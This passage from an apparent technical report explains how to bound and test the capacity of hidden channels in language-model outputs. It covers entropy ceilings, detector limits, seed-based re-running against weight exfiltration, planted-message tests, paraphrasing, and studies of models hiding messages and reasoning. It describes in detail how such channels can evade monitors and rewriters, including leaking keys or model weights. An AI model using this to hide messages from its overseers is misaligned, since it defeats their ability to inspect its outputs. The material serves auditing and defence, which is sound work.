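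A chain of thought has low entropy per token but is long. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 660,000 responses, reasoning included, to mathematics and science questions from five open-weight models of the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. Ordinary words had 0.39 to 1.28 bits per token, depending on the model, and digits had 0.04 to 0.16. In words split into two tokens, the first token averaged 0.65 bits and the second 0.07, because the first largely determines the second. Weighting each kind of token by its frequency gives roughly half a bit per token. The responses averaged about 10,000 tokens, so the total is about 4,600 bits per response, several times the entropy of the stories in the table. The true figure is slightly higher, because the analysis counted only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

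*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from Alibaba. Its tokens averaged 1.27 bits, excluding stock phrases such as "let us verify", which made up 15% of the text. Its reasoning on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition averaged 16,651 tokens, which would have about 21,000 bits at that rate. Both studies used the models' own probabilities, so their figures indicate how much room there is for hidden information, but they are not an upper bound when the model itself is the sender.

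Human writing has even more entropy. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, scored 925 Reddit stories with Llama-3.3-70B and found an average surprisal of 3.7 bits per token. The tuned models in the table had 1.2 to 1.6 bits per token when writing stories. Part of the difference is Llama's prediction error, which is included in the 3.7 bits. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that model-written text becomes more compressible as it gets longer, while human text does not. This is another reason to score whole outputs rather than extrapolate from a rate measured on short ones.

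One can also estimate entropy without a reference model by counting how often sequences of characters occur, but the result can be far too low. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) applied this method to essays from 18 models, using sequences of up to six characters, and obtained about 0.6 bits per word. With 45 possible characters, there are over 8 billion such sequences, far more than a text of some millions of words can cover, and a sequence that occurs only once looks perfectly predictable. Scharringhausen acknowledges this problem. At the highest temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common), the estimates were negative, which is impossible for an entropy. Underestimating entropy is dangerous in an upper bound because it makes the channel look smaller than it is.

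### Tokens and visible text

A language model produces tokens, but most readers see only the text they spell, and several token sequences can spell the same text. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, give the example of "mistrust", which can be a single token or "mis" followed by "trust". Suppose a model is certain to write this word but uses each spelling half the time. The tokens have 1 bit of entropy, while the visible text has none. In general,

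H(tokens) = H(text) + H(tokens|text),

so the entropy of the tokens is an upper bound for a reader of the text, though sometimes a loose one. The reverse is not true. If a receiver can see the tokens themselves, for example in a log, a bound on the text misses whatever the choice of spelling carries.

An auditor who has only the text must convert it back into tokens before scoring it, and normally uses the tokenizer's standard encoding. The exact probability of the text is the sum over all token sequences that produce it, so scoring only one of them gives too low a probability and too high a surprisal. The upper bound still holds, but it is looser. If the receiver sees the tokens, the auditor has to score the sequence that the model actually produced.

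A sender can get close to the limit set by the entropy of the visible text. Feng and colleagues derive this limit for messages hidden without changing the model's probabilities, and their scheme consistently approached it in English and Chinese. An earlier scheme used none of the entropy within each group of ambiguous tokens. Recovering most of that entropy raised the rate of hidden data by more than 160% in English and 25% in Chinese, with the largest gains when the model had many tokens to choose from. An auditor should therefore not assume that ambiguous spelling will keep a sender far below the text's entropy.

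Neither bound covers information carried by anything the auditor has not included in the output. If Y is the text, the timing of its delivery is a separate channel that needs its own measurement.

### Images and audio

The same inequality applies to images and sound, but the numbers are much larger. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has three 8-bit colour values per pixel, or 25 million bits in all. The last bit of each value, which changes the brightness by one level out of 256, accounts for 3.1 million of them. That is about 2,400 times the entropy of an average Gemma story. CD-quality stereo sound has 1.4 million bits per second, of which 88,200 are the last bits of samples. These last-bit figures only indicate the scale, since a sender could also make larger changes where the picture or sound is busy.

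The size of a file is always an upper bound on the information it can carry, and lossless compression tightens that bound. An auditor who can alter the outputs can lower the bound further with lossy compression. If every image leaves the system as a JPEG of at most 100 kilobytes, it can carry no more than about 800,000 bits, however much the original held. JPEG compression destroyed CycleGAN's hidden signal, but a sender that expected compression could hide its signal in the detail that survives.

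### Innocent variety

The bound counts ordinary variation as possible hidden content, so a high figure is not evidence of a hidden message. A low figure is more useful because it rules out messages larger than the bound. If a valid reference confirmed the averages in the table, Gemma's coding answers, at 23 bits, could not on average reveal all of the 32-bit key that the models in *TrojanStego* leak. Every other entry in the table exceeds 32 bits, so for those entries this bound alone could not rule out a single answer leaking the whole key.

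Improving the reference cannot solve this problem. Even a perfect reference removes only its own error, and the average surprisal then equals the entropy of the outputs, including the part due to chance. To get a lower figure, the auditor needs evidence about how the outputs were chosen or must restrict the model's choices.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested two ways to lower this bound. In the first, Claude Opus, a large model from Anthropic, rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible. The solutions became about four times shorter, but their total surprisal fell only by about half, because the rewriting mostly removed predictable phrases. In the second, more drastic test, the smaller Claude Haiku wrote the answers and Opus could only reply yes or no to ten questions from Haiku about them. This limits the channel from Opus to at most 10 bits, and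 calculating that limit requires no reference model. The method closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Haiku did about as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from the questioning itself.

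## Tighter upper bounds from detection limits and from re-running the model

The entropy ceiling applies to every sender, including one that does not care about detection. A hidden channel must also escape notice, so its outputs have to look statistically ordinary. This greatly limits a clumsy sender, but not one that knows the model's exact probabilities. An auditor who can re-run the model can also lower the ceiling for both kinds of sender.

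### What a detector can tell

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a statistical test. A detector sees an output and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary outputs, P, or from the distribution of message-carrying outputs, Q. Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure if

D(P‖Q) ≤ ε,

where D is the KL divergence. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and no detector can do better than guess. Cachin also allows for circumstances that everyone knows, such as the news or the weather, by comparing the two distributions given those circumstances. For a language model, the prompt plays this role.

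The definition limits all detectors at once, because no processing of an output can increase the divergence, and a detector's verdict is a kind of processing. If a detector flags a share α of ordinary outputs and misses a share β of message-carrying ones, then

α log(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log((1−α)/β) ≤ ε.

A detector that is wrong 45% of the time in both directions flags 55% of message-carrying outputs and 45% of ordinary ones. Its advantage, the difference between these rates, is 0.1. The left side is then 0.1 × ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.02 nats (0.029 in bits, the unit Cachin uses). A divergence of 0.02 nats limits every detector to an advantage of about 0.1. At that divergence, an auditor who never flags an ordinary output would miss at least 98% of message-carrying ones.

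The 0.02 nats must be the total for everything the detector can inspect. Cachin also gives a version of the definition for long series of independent outputs, in which ε is the average per output. If each output diverges by 0.02 nats, the detector's chance of a miss eventually falls by a factor of about seven with every 100 further outputs, so the sender cannot stay hidden for long. Even an average that shrinks to zero may not keep the sender hidden, because the total can still grow without limit, as Wang and Moulin (2008) point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*.

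Cachin warns that the definition's usefulness depends on how accurately ordinary outputs are described. If prisoners normally exchanged strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, but no warden would allow such letters.

The KL divergence limits the best possible detector, and a real one may be much weaker. Harmsen and Pearlman proved a theorem that gives the capacity for any given detector. This capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can get information to the receiver while triggering the detector no more often than some permitted rate. One of their examples is a detector that flags any string of bits with more ones than zeros. It passes 11 of the 16 possible four-bit strings, so a sender that must never trigger it can convey log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits instead of 4. It also passes more than half of all 1,000-bit strings, so the sender loses less than 1 bit out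 of 1,000. A detector that checks a single feature therefore hardly limits a sender that knows what that feature is.

### The square-root law

Much of the theory of detection comes from image steganography, in which the sender alters an existing picture without knowing exactly how ordinary pictures are distributed, and so leaves a statistical trace. Under the square-root law, the length of the message that such an imperfect sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of material available to hide it in. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves the law for sequences of random bits, a simple case that extends easily to text.

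Suppose a text has 10,000 places with two equally good wordings, and an honest model picks the first wording half the time. An imperfect sender uses 100 of these places for its message, and in those 100 the first wording comes up 60% of the time. The expected number of first wordings rises from 5,000 to 5,010. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 50, so counting wordings provides little evidence of a message. With n places, m of them used, the total divergence in this example is about 0.02 × m²/n nats, or 0.02 nats here.

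If the text were 100 times as long and the sender still used one place in 100, it would use 10,000 places and the divergence would rise to 2 nats. To keep the divergence at 0.02 nats, the sender can use only 1,000 places. Each place used carries at most 0.97 bits, so the message grows only tenfold, from about 97 bits to 970, and its share of the text's entropy falls from about 1% to 0.1%. The message grows more slowly than the text because the shift in the count is proportional to the message's length, whereas the chance variation that conceals the shift grows only with the square root of the text's length.

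Experiments agree well with the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement for four detection methods. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, measured the largest message that left a detector's error rate unchanged as JPEG images grew. The message size rose with the image's usable size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, so 100 times the material allowed 11 or 12 times the message. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives a more generous theoretical variant, in which a sender that alters about √n symbols can hide on the order of √n log n bits if no noise corrupts the text in transit. By that formula, 100 times the text allows about 15 times the message.

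A capacity in bits per token is therefore misleading for imperfect senders, because the safe rate falls as the text gets longer. Filler instead proposes the root rate, which is the message size divided by the square root of the size of the material.

The law applies to whatever the auditor analyses together. 100 outputs of equal length can safely carry about 10 times as much hidden data as one output if the auditor pools the evidence, but 100 times as much if the auditor tests each output separately. Pooling is therefore valuable, but Harmsen and Pearlman observe that detectors typically work one image at a time, and Ker lists good ways of pooling among the unsolved problems.

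### When the sender knows the distribution

The square-root law does not apply to a sender that knows the distribution of ordinary outputs exactly. Such a sender can match that distribution, so the divergence is zero and the message can grow in proportion to the text. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, says that perfect security is possible only with this knowledge. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build such a system for digital media, because neither side knows exactly how the material is distributed. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) suggests that researchers reached square-root results in some models and proportional ones in others mainly because they disagreed about which senders are realistic.

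With a language model, a sender that controls the sampler has access to the exact distribution of ordinary outputs, if "ordinary" means what the honest model would write. The model computes the probability of every token it might produce, whereas nobody can write down the probability of a holiday photograph.

The entropy ceiling still applies to such a sender. To show how much the sender can hide below it, Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. Under this theorem, if standard cryptography works, then for any efficient detector there is a scheme that the detector catches hardly more often than it flags honest text. That scheme can carry nearly as many bits as the surprisal of the most likely output. In the earlier example of eight answers, one of which appears 90% of the time, this surprisal is 0.15 bits, while the entropy is 0.75 bits. The scheme may take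 an impractical amount of computation. Over whole texts, however, the purpose-built schemes described earlier come close to the full entropy.

The rate also depends on what the receiver knows. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) derives the capacity for a receiver that shares a key with the sender but cannot see the model's probabilities. The theorem covers models that work on several tokens at once, and it requires the statistical deviation to vanish as the text gets longer. In the paper's example, every position has two equally likely tokens, so the entropy is 1 bit per token. A receiver that does not know which two tokens were possible can still get about 0.5 bits per token, half the rate it could get with access to the model. The total therefore still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

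A sender that can sample from the model but cannot see its probabilities is much more limited. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proved that the number of samples such a sender needs grows exponentially with the hidden rate. If the number doubles with each bit, hiding 10 bits in an output takes about 1,000 samples, and hiding 30 bits about a billion.

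An auditor should therefore not report a square-root figure as an upper bound for a language model without good reason to think the sender is imperfect. If the sender controls the sampler, examining the text alone does not lower the entropy ceiling. If the model is the sender, the auditor also lacks a reliable sample of ordinary outputs to compare against.

### Re-running with the same random numbers

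A detector that sees only the text has to accept anything the honest model might plausibly have written. Samplers usually compute their random numbers from a starting value called the seed. In principle, the model, prompt, settings and seed together determine the output, so an auditor who has all four can work out what the model should have written. If the auditor knows the seed R, the upper bound falls from H(Y|X) to H(Y|X,R), the variation that remains once the prompt and seed are known.

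This remainder is small but not zero. Computers round their results, so (a+b)+c can differ slightly from a+(b+c), and the order of the additions varies with the hardware and with the number of requests a server handles at once. The difference occasionally changes which token the sampler picks. To see how often this happens, Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and drew the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and almost all the others had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation.

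In the proposed system, the service logs every prompt, output and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample. The trusted server passes the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one go, which gives the probabilities at every position, and uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked. This is at least three times faster than generating the text again, and one mismatch does not throw off the rest of the comparison.

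The server then estimates which tokens numerical noise could plausibly have produced at each position, and accepts only those. A position with one acceptable token can carry no information, while one with two can carry up to 1 bit and one with eight up to 3 bits. Adding up log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens over all positions gives an upper bound for the whole answer, however the sender encodes the message. The argument is the same as for a surprisal threshold, except that knowing the seed leaves far fewer outputs to count.

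### What the measurement found

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. The 0.5% limit mentioned earlier is their result for the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. That limit would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about 1 day to more than 200.

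The paper gives two different figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², which is 1%, but the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, which is 0.01%. If errors are independent, a rate of 1% would flag at least one token in 99% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 0.01% would do so in about 5%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which proposes hardware for verifying what leaves an AI data centre, cites the rate as 0.01%.

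The paper's accounting supports the lower figure. It assumes that a flagged token could have been any token in the vocabulary, so it counts each one at the full 17.2 bits. If the check flagged 1% of tokens, those tokens alone would allow 1% of the maximum information to be extracted, twice the reported total. The abstract's statement is true as an upper limit, but the main result requires a rate well below 1%.

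The 0.5% is a share of the most that a token could carry if every entry in the vocabulary were equally likely, not of the text's entropy. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it corresponds to 0.086 bits per token. The table below compares upper bounds for a 500-token answer when the sampler is the sender. The comparison is approximate because Yang and colleagues measured the entropies on other models.

| What the auditor relies on | Bits per token | Bits per answer |
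|---|---|---|
| Size of the vocabulary | 17.2 | 8,600 |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities | 0.36 to 1.1 | 180 to 550 |
| Re-running with a known seed, as measured | below 0.086 | below 43 |
| Re-running, if the receiver lacks the seed | about 0.02 | about 10 |
| Re-running, if the computation is exactly repeatable | 0 | 0 |

The 200-fold slowdown is therefore relative to a sender that chooses freely from the whole vocabulary and so would produce gibberish. The improvement over the entropy ceiling is roughly 4-fold to 13-fold, which is still substantial, but 43 bits would be enough for the 32-bit key in *TrojanStego*.

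The fourth row comes from a theorem rather than a measurement. It assumes that the receiver cannot learn the seed, that the random number for each token depends on the tokens before it, and that the sender has little time to search for convenient outputs. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, which gives 0.02 bits per token plus a small margin. They describe this as a very simplified picture. (Another of their theorems assumes more and should be tighter, but its formula, as printed, gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values.)

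Data can leak quickly even at a low rate per token if the volume of text is large enough. Cankaya and colleagues round the measured rate to 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The channel would carry about 40 million bits a second, enough to move a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, because they assume that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the sender controls every output. The estimate is shorter than Rinberg and colleagues' 200 days mainly because the cluster produces far more text, about 35 trillion tokens a day.

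### What the bound assumes

Rinberg and colleagues counted the acceptable tokens along honest answers to ordinary prompts. A sender might find prompts or passages in which numerical noise makes more tokens acceptable, and they say it is still unknown how much capacity this would add. Longer prompts weakened the check slightly in their tests, which went up to 12,000 tokens. An auditor who needs a firm bound should therefore add up the acceptable tokens in the actual traffic rather than rely on an average from a benchmark.

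The logs must be complete and tamper-proof. The trusted server must be honest, and the sender must not be able to predict which outputs the server will check. The sender must have no influence over the seeds, because otherwise the choice of seed could carry the message and the re-run would still match perfectly.

Because the server checks only a sample of outputs, the bound applies only to what a sender can leak without detection. A sender willing to risk detection can hide more data in each output until a check catches it. If 1% of outputs carry hidden data, about 460 random checks will include at least one of them with 99% probability, so the sample need not be large. To keep such outputs from being sent, the service would have to hold each answer until it passes the check.

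Removing the numerical noise would lower the bound further. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already repeatable to the last bit on many systems if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. They add that in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a large production model repeatable regardless of how many requests it handles at once. If every output were exactly repeatable, any deviation would be evidence of tampering or a fault, and the sampler could not have hidden anything in a complete answer that passed the check.

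Answers that break off early could still carry hidden data, because a re-run cannot show whether a hardware failure was genuine. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the stopping point of an 8,000-token answer can carry at most 13 bits. They expect about 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, which would allow roughly 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years, but a 32-bit key could be leaked in three failures.

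Even if re-running the model reproduces its outputs exactly, this does not help when the model encodes the secret as part of its normal behaviour, a case Rinberg and colleagues exclude. The bound from re-running could then be 0 bits while every answer leaks a 32-bit key, so the auditor has to go back to the looser bound from a reference model.

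## A lower bound from planted messages

The bounds so far limit what a hidden channel can carry, but none of them shows that it carries anything. To test this, the auditor can use a planted message, a random message that the sender is asked to hide and a receiver to recover. The number of bits that get through gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity. The test needs no reference model, and it works even when the model itself is the sender, a case where re-running the model gives no bound.

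### Running the test

Roger and Greenblatt set out the procedure in 2023. The auditor gives the sender a real request and a message of n random bits. The sender writes an answer. A separate receiver sees the request and the answer, but not the message, and guesses the message. A judge scores the quality of the answer, and the auditor repeats this with new requests and new messages. Roger and Greenblatt used 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions. In the schemes that relied on prompting, the messages were 4 to 30 bits long.

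The messages have to be random because a receiver that can predict them could get them right without reading the sender's output. A blind guess at n random bits succeeds on average once in 2ⁿ attempts, so the auditor knows exactly how much evidence a success provides. The sender and receiver may agree on a method, but only before the auditor draws the message, because a later agreement could itself carry the message. For the same reason, the receiver must not share a memory, a log or a conversation with the sender.

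The definition of hidden capacity allows only acceptable outputs that an ordinary reader does not find odd, so the test needs a quality check. Roger and Greenblatt compared the quality of the same model's answers with and without hidden messages. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo score how suspicious each answer looked. An auditor can include both checks in the success rate by counting every poor or suspicious answer as a failure, even if the receiver read the message correctly.

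The result also depends on message length. A test with 8-bit messages can't show a capacity above 8 bits, but one with 500-bit messages may fail every time even if the channel could carry 100 bits. It makes sense to try several lengths in a pilot run, pick one, and then run the real test with fresh messages.

### From a success rate to bits

Suppose the receiver recovers the whole message with frequency f. Roger and Greenblatt convert this into bits by assuming that the channel either delivers the message perfectly or scrambles it completely. Before reading the answer, the receiver faces n bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, its guess is right with probability f, and the remaining probability, 1 − f, is spread equally over the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages. The information conveyed is n minus the entropy of that distribution:

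C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

If 8-bit messages arrive intact half the time, the first subtracted term is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits and the second is 0.5 × log₂(255/0.5), or about 4.5 bits. That leaves about 8 − 5 = 3 bits per answer.

Multiplying the length by the success rate would give 4 bits. The missing bit is lost because the receiver doesn't know which guesses are right. If the receiver did know, it would get 8 bits half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. The table shows that this loss hardly matters for long messages. Its first row is the example of the careless copyist from the first section.

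| Message length | Recovered whole | Length × success rate | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 90% | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 8 bits | 50% | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30 bits | 9% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 128 bits | 50% | 64 | 63 |

Real channels do not scramble messages so neatly. A receiver may get most of a message right, or confuse only certain messages with each other. Roger and Greenblatt note that their formula then underestimates the capacity, and a result from the 1950s, Fano's inequality, proves it. Imagine someone who has the receiver's guess and wants to know the true message. They need to learn whether the guess is right, which takes at most h(f) bits, where h(f) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability f. If it is wrong, they need to learn which of the other messages is the true one, which takes at most log₂(2ⁿ − 1) bits. So

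H(S|Ŝ) ≤ h(f) + (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1),

where S is the planted message and Ŝ is the receiver's guess. Subtracting the right-hand side from n gives the same formula as before. It is therefore a valid lower bound whatever pattern the errors follow, as long as the messages are random.

The auditor observes only the success rate in a sample, so the bound needs a confidence interval. Suppose the receiver recovers all of 100 random 128-bit messages. A channel that fails 3% of the time would still produce 100 successes in a row nearly 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. At that rate, h(f) is 0.19 bits and the possible failures subtract another 0.03 × 128 = 3.84 bits, so the lower bound is about 124 bits, compared with 128 if f were set to 1. With ten successes out of ten, the bound would be 94 bits, and with a single success, about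 6.

The auditor can certify such a large figure from so few outputs because they drew the messages and know their entropy. Estimators that work from samples alone face a limit on what they can certify, as a later section explains. The calculation assumes that the 100 trials are independent and that the auditor fixed the method in advance. An auditor who tries 20 hiding schemes and reports the best has to use a stricter confidence level for each, which lowers the certified figure from 124 bits to about 120 when all 100 trials succeed.

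Counting only whole messages can miss much of the hidden information. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a language model with a few extra layers trained to hide random 128-bit secrets. The receiver got 12.8% of the bits wrong. If those errors were independent, a message would arrive intact about once in 40 million attempts, and the success-rate formula would give a lower bound of zero. But an auditor can apply Fano's inequality to each bit separately. A random bit that arrives with a 12.8% error rate conveys at least 1 − h(0.128) = 0.45 bits, so the 128 bits together convey at least 57.

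Roger and Greenblatt also tried this bit-by-bit estimate and found that it drastically underestimated the capacity of some schemes. The earlier example shows why. If 8-bit messages arrive whole half the time and scrambled otherwise, each bit is wrong about a quarter of the time, and the bit-by-bit estimate is 1.5 bits instead of 3. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, and the auditor should decide before the test which one to report. A third estimate, which counted the wrong bits in each message, gave the highest capacities, but mostly because it overfit. When Roger and Greenblatt applied it to 256 random messages, it still gave 0.1 bits.

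### Before and after rewriting

An auditor may also want to know how much of a message survives if another model rewrites the text before anyone reads it. The data-processing inequality says that no processing of a signal can add information about its source. A rewriter that sees the answer but not the message cannot put more of the message into its version, Z, than the original, Y, contained. The receiver's guess is one more step of processing, so

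I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y).

This means that any receiver's score, even a poor receiver's, is a lower bound on what the text contains, and that rewriting can only reduce the capacity. It therefore makes sense to run the test on both the original and the rewritten answers.

Roger and Greenblatt did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rewriter. Before rewriting, several of their schemes conveyed multiple bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, nearly all conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, which is the source of the earlier figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the schemes that damaged quality most conveyed more than 1 bit. By comparison, answers to the same general instructions from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average entropy of 783 bits. Rewriting lowered scores on the general instructions by 8%, but lowered those on mathematics only slightly.

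Some of the hidden information survived because the rewriter and the receiver look for the same message, and the receiver sometimes finds it when the rewriter doesn't. If each independently spots an n-bit message with probability q, the channel carries roughly nq(1 − q) bits. With a 30-bit message and a rewriter that catches it nine times in ten, that is still 2.7 bits. One scheme of this kind conveyed an average of 2 bits after rewriting, even though Roger and Greenblatt had programmed it to replace suspicious-looking answers with ordinary ones that hid nothing.

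Roger and Greenblatt read their result as a ceiling on what language models could hide from a rewriter. This assumes that human-written programs with access to language models hide data at least as well as a model could by itself. They acknowledged that a more advanced model might find methods that people would not. In later work on watermarks, which hide a text's origin in its wording, *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both report that a few bits per text or more can survive rewriting. Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 figures are best taken as a record of what their schemes achieved against the rewriter they used.

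Each test gives only a lower bound, so the drop between the two doesn't measure how much information the rewriting removed. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, paraphrased the texts with the 128-bit secrets, the receiver's error rate rose from 12.8% to 48.7%, and the demonstrated capacity fell from 57 bits to less than 0.1. The existing receiver could no longer read the texts, but they may still have held information, since a sender and receiver trained to expect paraphrasing might do better.

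### What recovery scores leave out

A recovery score depends on both the sender and the receiver, so a low score isn't enough to tell which of them failed. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of failure. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, hid short phrases in 7,200 answers, following six instructions. Each model then tried to read the phrases hidden in its own answers. Separately, a program that knew each phrase checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text. In 168 cases, the program could reconstruct the phrase but the model had failed to read it.

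The choice of receiver made a far larger difference. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 texts, each containing a phrase that the program could reconstruct. Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 1. An auditor using only Claude Haiku as the receiver would have concluded that these texts contained almost no hidden information.

Follow-up tests on 72 of Gemini's texts suggest that the weaker receivers struggled mainly to find the relevant features of the text. With instructions on how to find them, Claude Haiku's score rose from 5 to 57, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30. When the researchers gave them the correct features, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude Haiku 56. An auditor can often use an ordinary program to find the features.

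High scores can also mislead. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden phrase differed by one character. Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 cases and returned the edited phrase in only 4. For instance, one edited text contained "meeia molds us", and Gemini returned "media molds us". It was evidently correcting the phrase to fit ordinary English. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was not ignoring the text.

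A phrase of 20 characters takes 160 bits to store at 8 bits per character, but the messages came from a list of only 412 distinct phrases, so recovering one conveys at most log₂ 412 ≈ 8.7 bits on average. The figure is lower if some phrases come up more often than others. The success-rate formula does not apply to such messages as it stands, because it assumes that every string of n bits is equally likely. With random bits, a receiver has no basis for repairing a message. A version with one bit changed is just as plausible as the original, so a receiver given that version would be wrong to return the original.

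The checking program was given the phrase to look for, and a program that tries enough readings of a text will eventually find a short message by chance. Tailor and colleagues tested for this by running the program on 1,500 texts paired with the wrong phrases, and it found no matches. Even so, a receiver without the message would not know which reading to trust. If the program tries 1,024 readings and one of them is a random 128-bit message, the receiver would need another 10 bits to identify it, so the text demonstrates 118 bits.

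The program also could not account for 946 of the 4,821 messages that the models recovered from their own texts. The researchers added some of its methods only after looking through the texts and noticing patterns that the instructions had not specified. Those additions raised the share of Gemini's texts with a confirmed message from 43% to 71% and moved Gemini from last place to first, although the texts had not changed.

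Some decoding failures occur because a receiver that sees only the visible text may reconstruct different tokens from those the sender used. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models (2025)* found that this caused errors in about 5% to 10% of 128-bit messages, depending on the model. At a 10% failure rate, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of at most 115 bits instead of 128.

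The standard measure in the field is bits per token, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography (2026)* defines as the number of embedded bits divided by the number of tokens. Published rates may therefore include bits that the receiver never recovered, so the auditor has to correct the rate for errors to get a demonstrated capacity.

### What models have managed

Planted messages test whether a model can pass on something it has been given. It would be more worrying if a model could use hidden content to work through a problem, inside text that appears to be about something else. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared the two abilities in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. By their account, Mathew and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden messaging can emerge when a model trains against a monitor. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues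 found that leading models could pass hidden messages, but their best evidence of hidden computation was a model that kept track of a single yes-or-no value through a few updates. When Schulz and colleagues repeated that experiment, they concluded that even this was probably not computation in the hidden text.

In the new experiments, a model answered an ordinary question while recording a series of values in the answer. The prompt supplied the values in the messaging condition, while in the computing condition the model had to work them out step by step, for example by following a ball as five cups changed places. A program read the values back, so the result did not depend on a receiver's ability to decode them, and GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious each answer looked.

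Several leading models could pass messages accurately and inconspicuously after seeing only a description and two examples. Each message had ten values with five possibilities each, so it carried at most 23 bits. Almost none of the models could use the same method to compute. They recorded the first few values correctly but did no better than chance on the rest, which suggests that they had worked out the first steps internally and only written down the results.

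Training widened the gap between messaging and computing. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned messaging almost perfectly in about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards. After 760 steps, it still recorded only 69% of the computed values correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When Schulz and colleagues trained six models on worked examples, the models needed 300 to 2,100 steps to learn messaging. Computing took 2.4 to 20 times as many, and several combinations of model and task never succeeded within the limits set.

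(An average such as 69% is a poor guide to bits. A model that gets the first two of five yes-or-no values right and guesses the rest scores 70%. It conveys 2 bits, but the bit-by-bit formula applied to the average gives only 0.6. An auditor should calculate the figure for each position and add them up.)

The exception was the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The model had to try many random packings, so its answer was full of arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to record all 24 values correctly here. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100% accuracy within about 20 steps.

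To check whether models were using the hidden values, Schulz and colleagues altered one value partway through. None of the successful trained models recovered the correct sequence after the first three or four positions. Most carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the values hidden in their own output. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence. They also point out that AI agents make many similar arbitrary choices in their work, such as how to name variables in a program.

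Models built to hide messages can hide far more than models that are only prompted to do so. The model with the 128-bit secrets reached about 1.8 bits per token. If that published rate counts embedded bits, correcting for the model's errors leaves at least 0.8 bits per token.

### When the test fails

If the receiver recovers a random 128-bit message, that is strong evidence that the channel carried it, because the receiver is extremely unlikely to guess it by chance. Failure shows only that this sender and this receiver did not transmit the message with the help they had. If 100 attempts all fail, the demonstrated capacity is zero, but the true capacity could be anything up to the upper bound.

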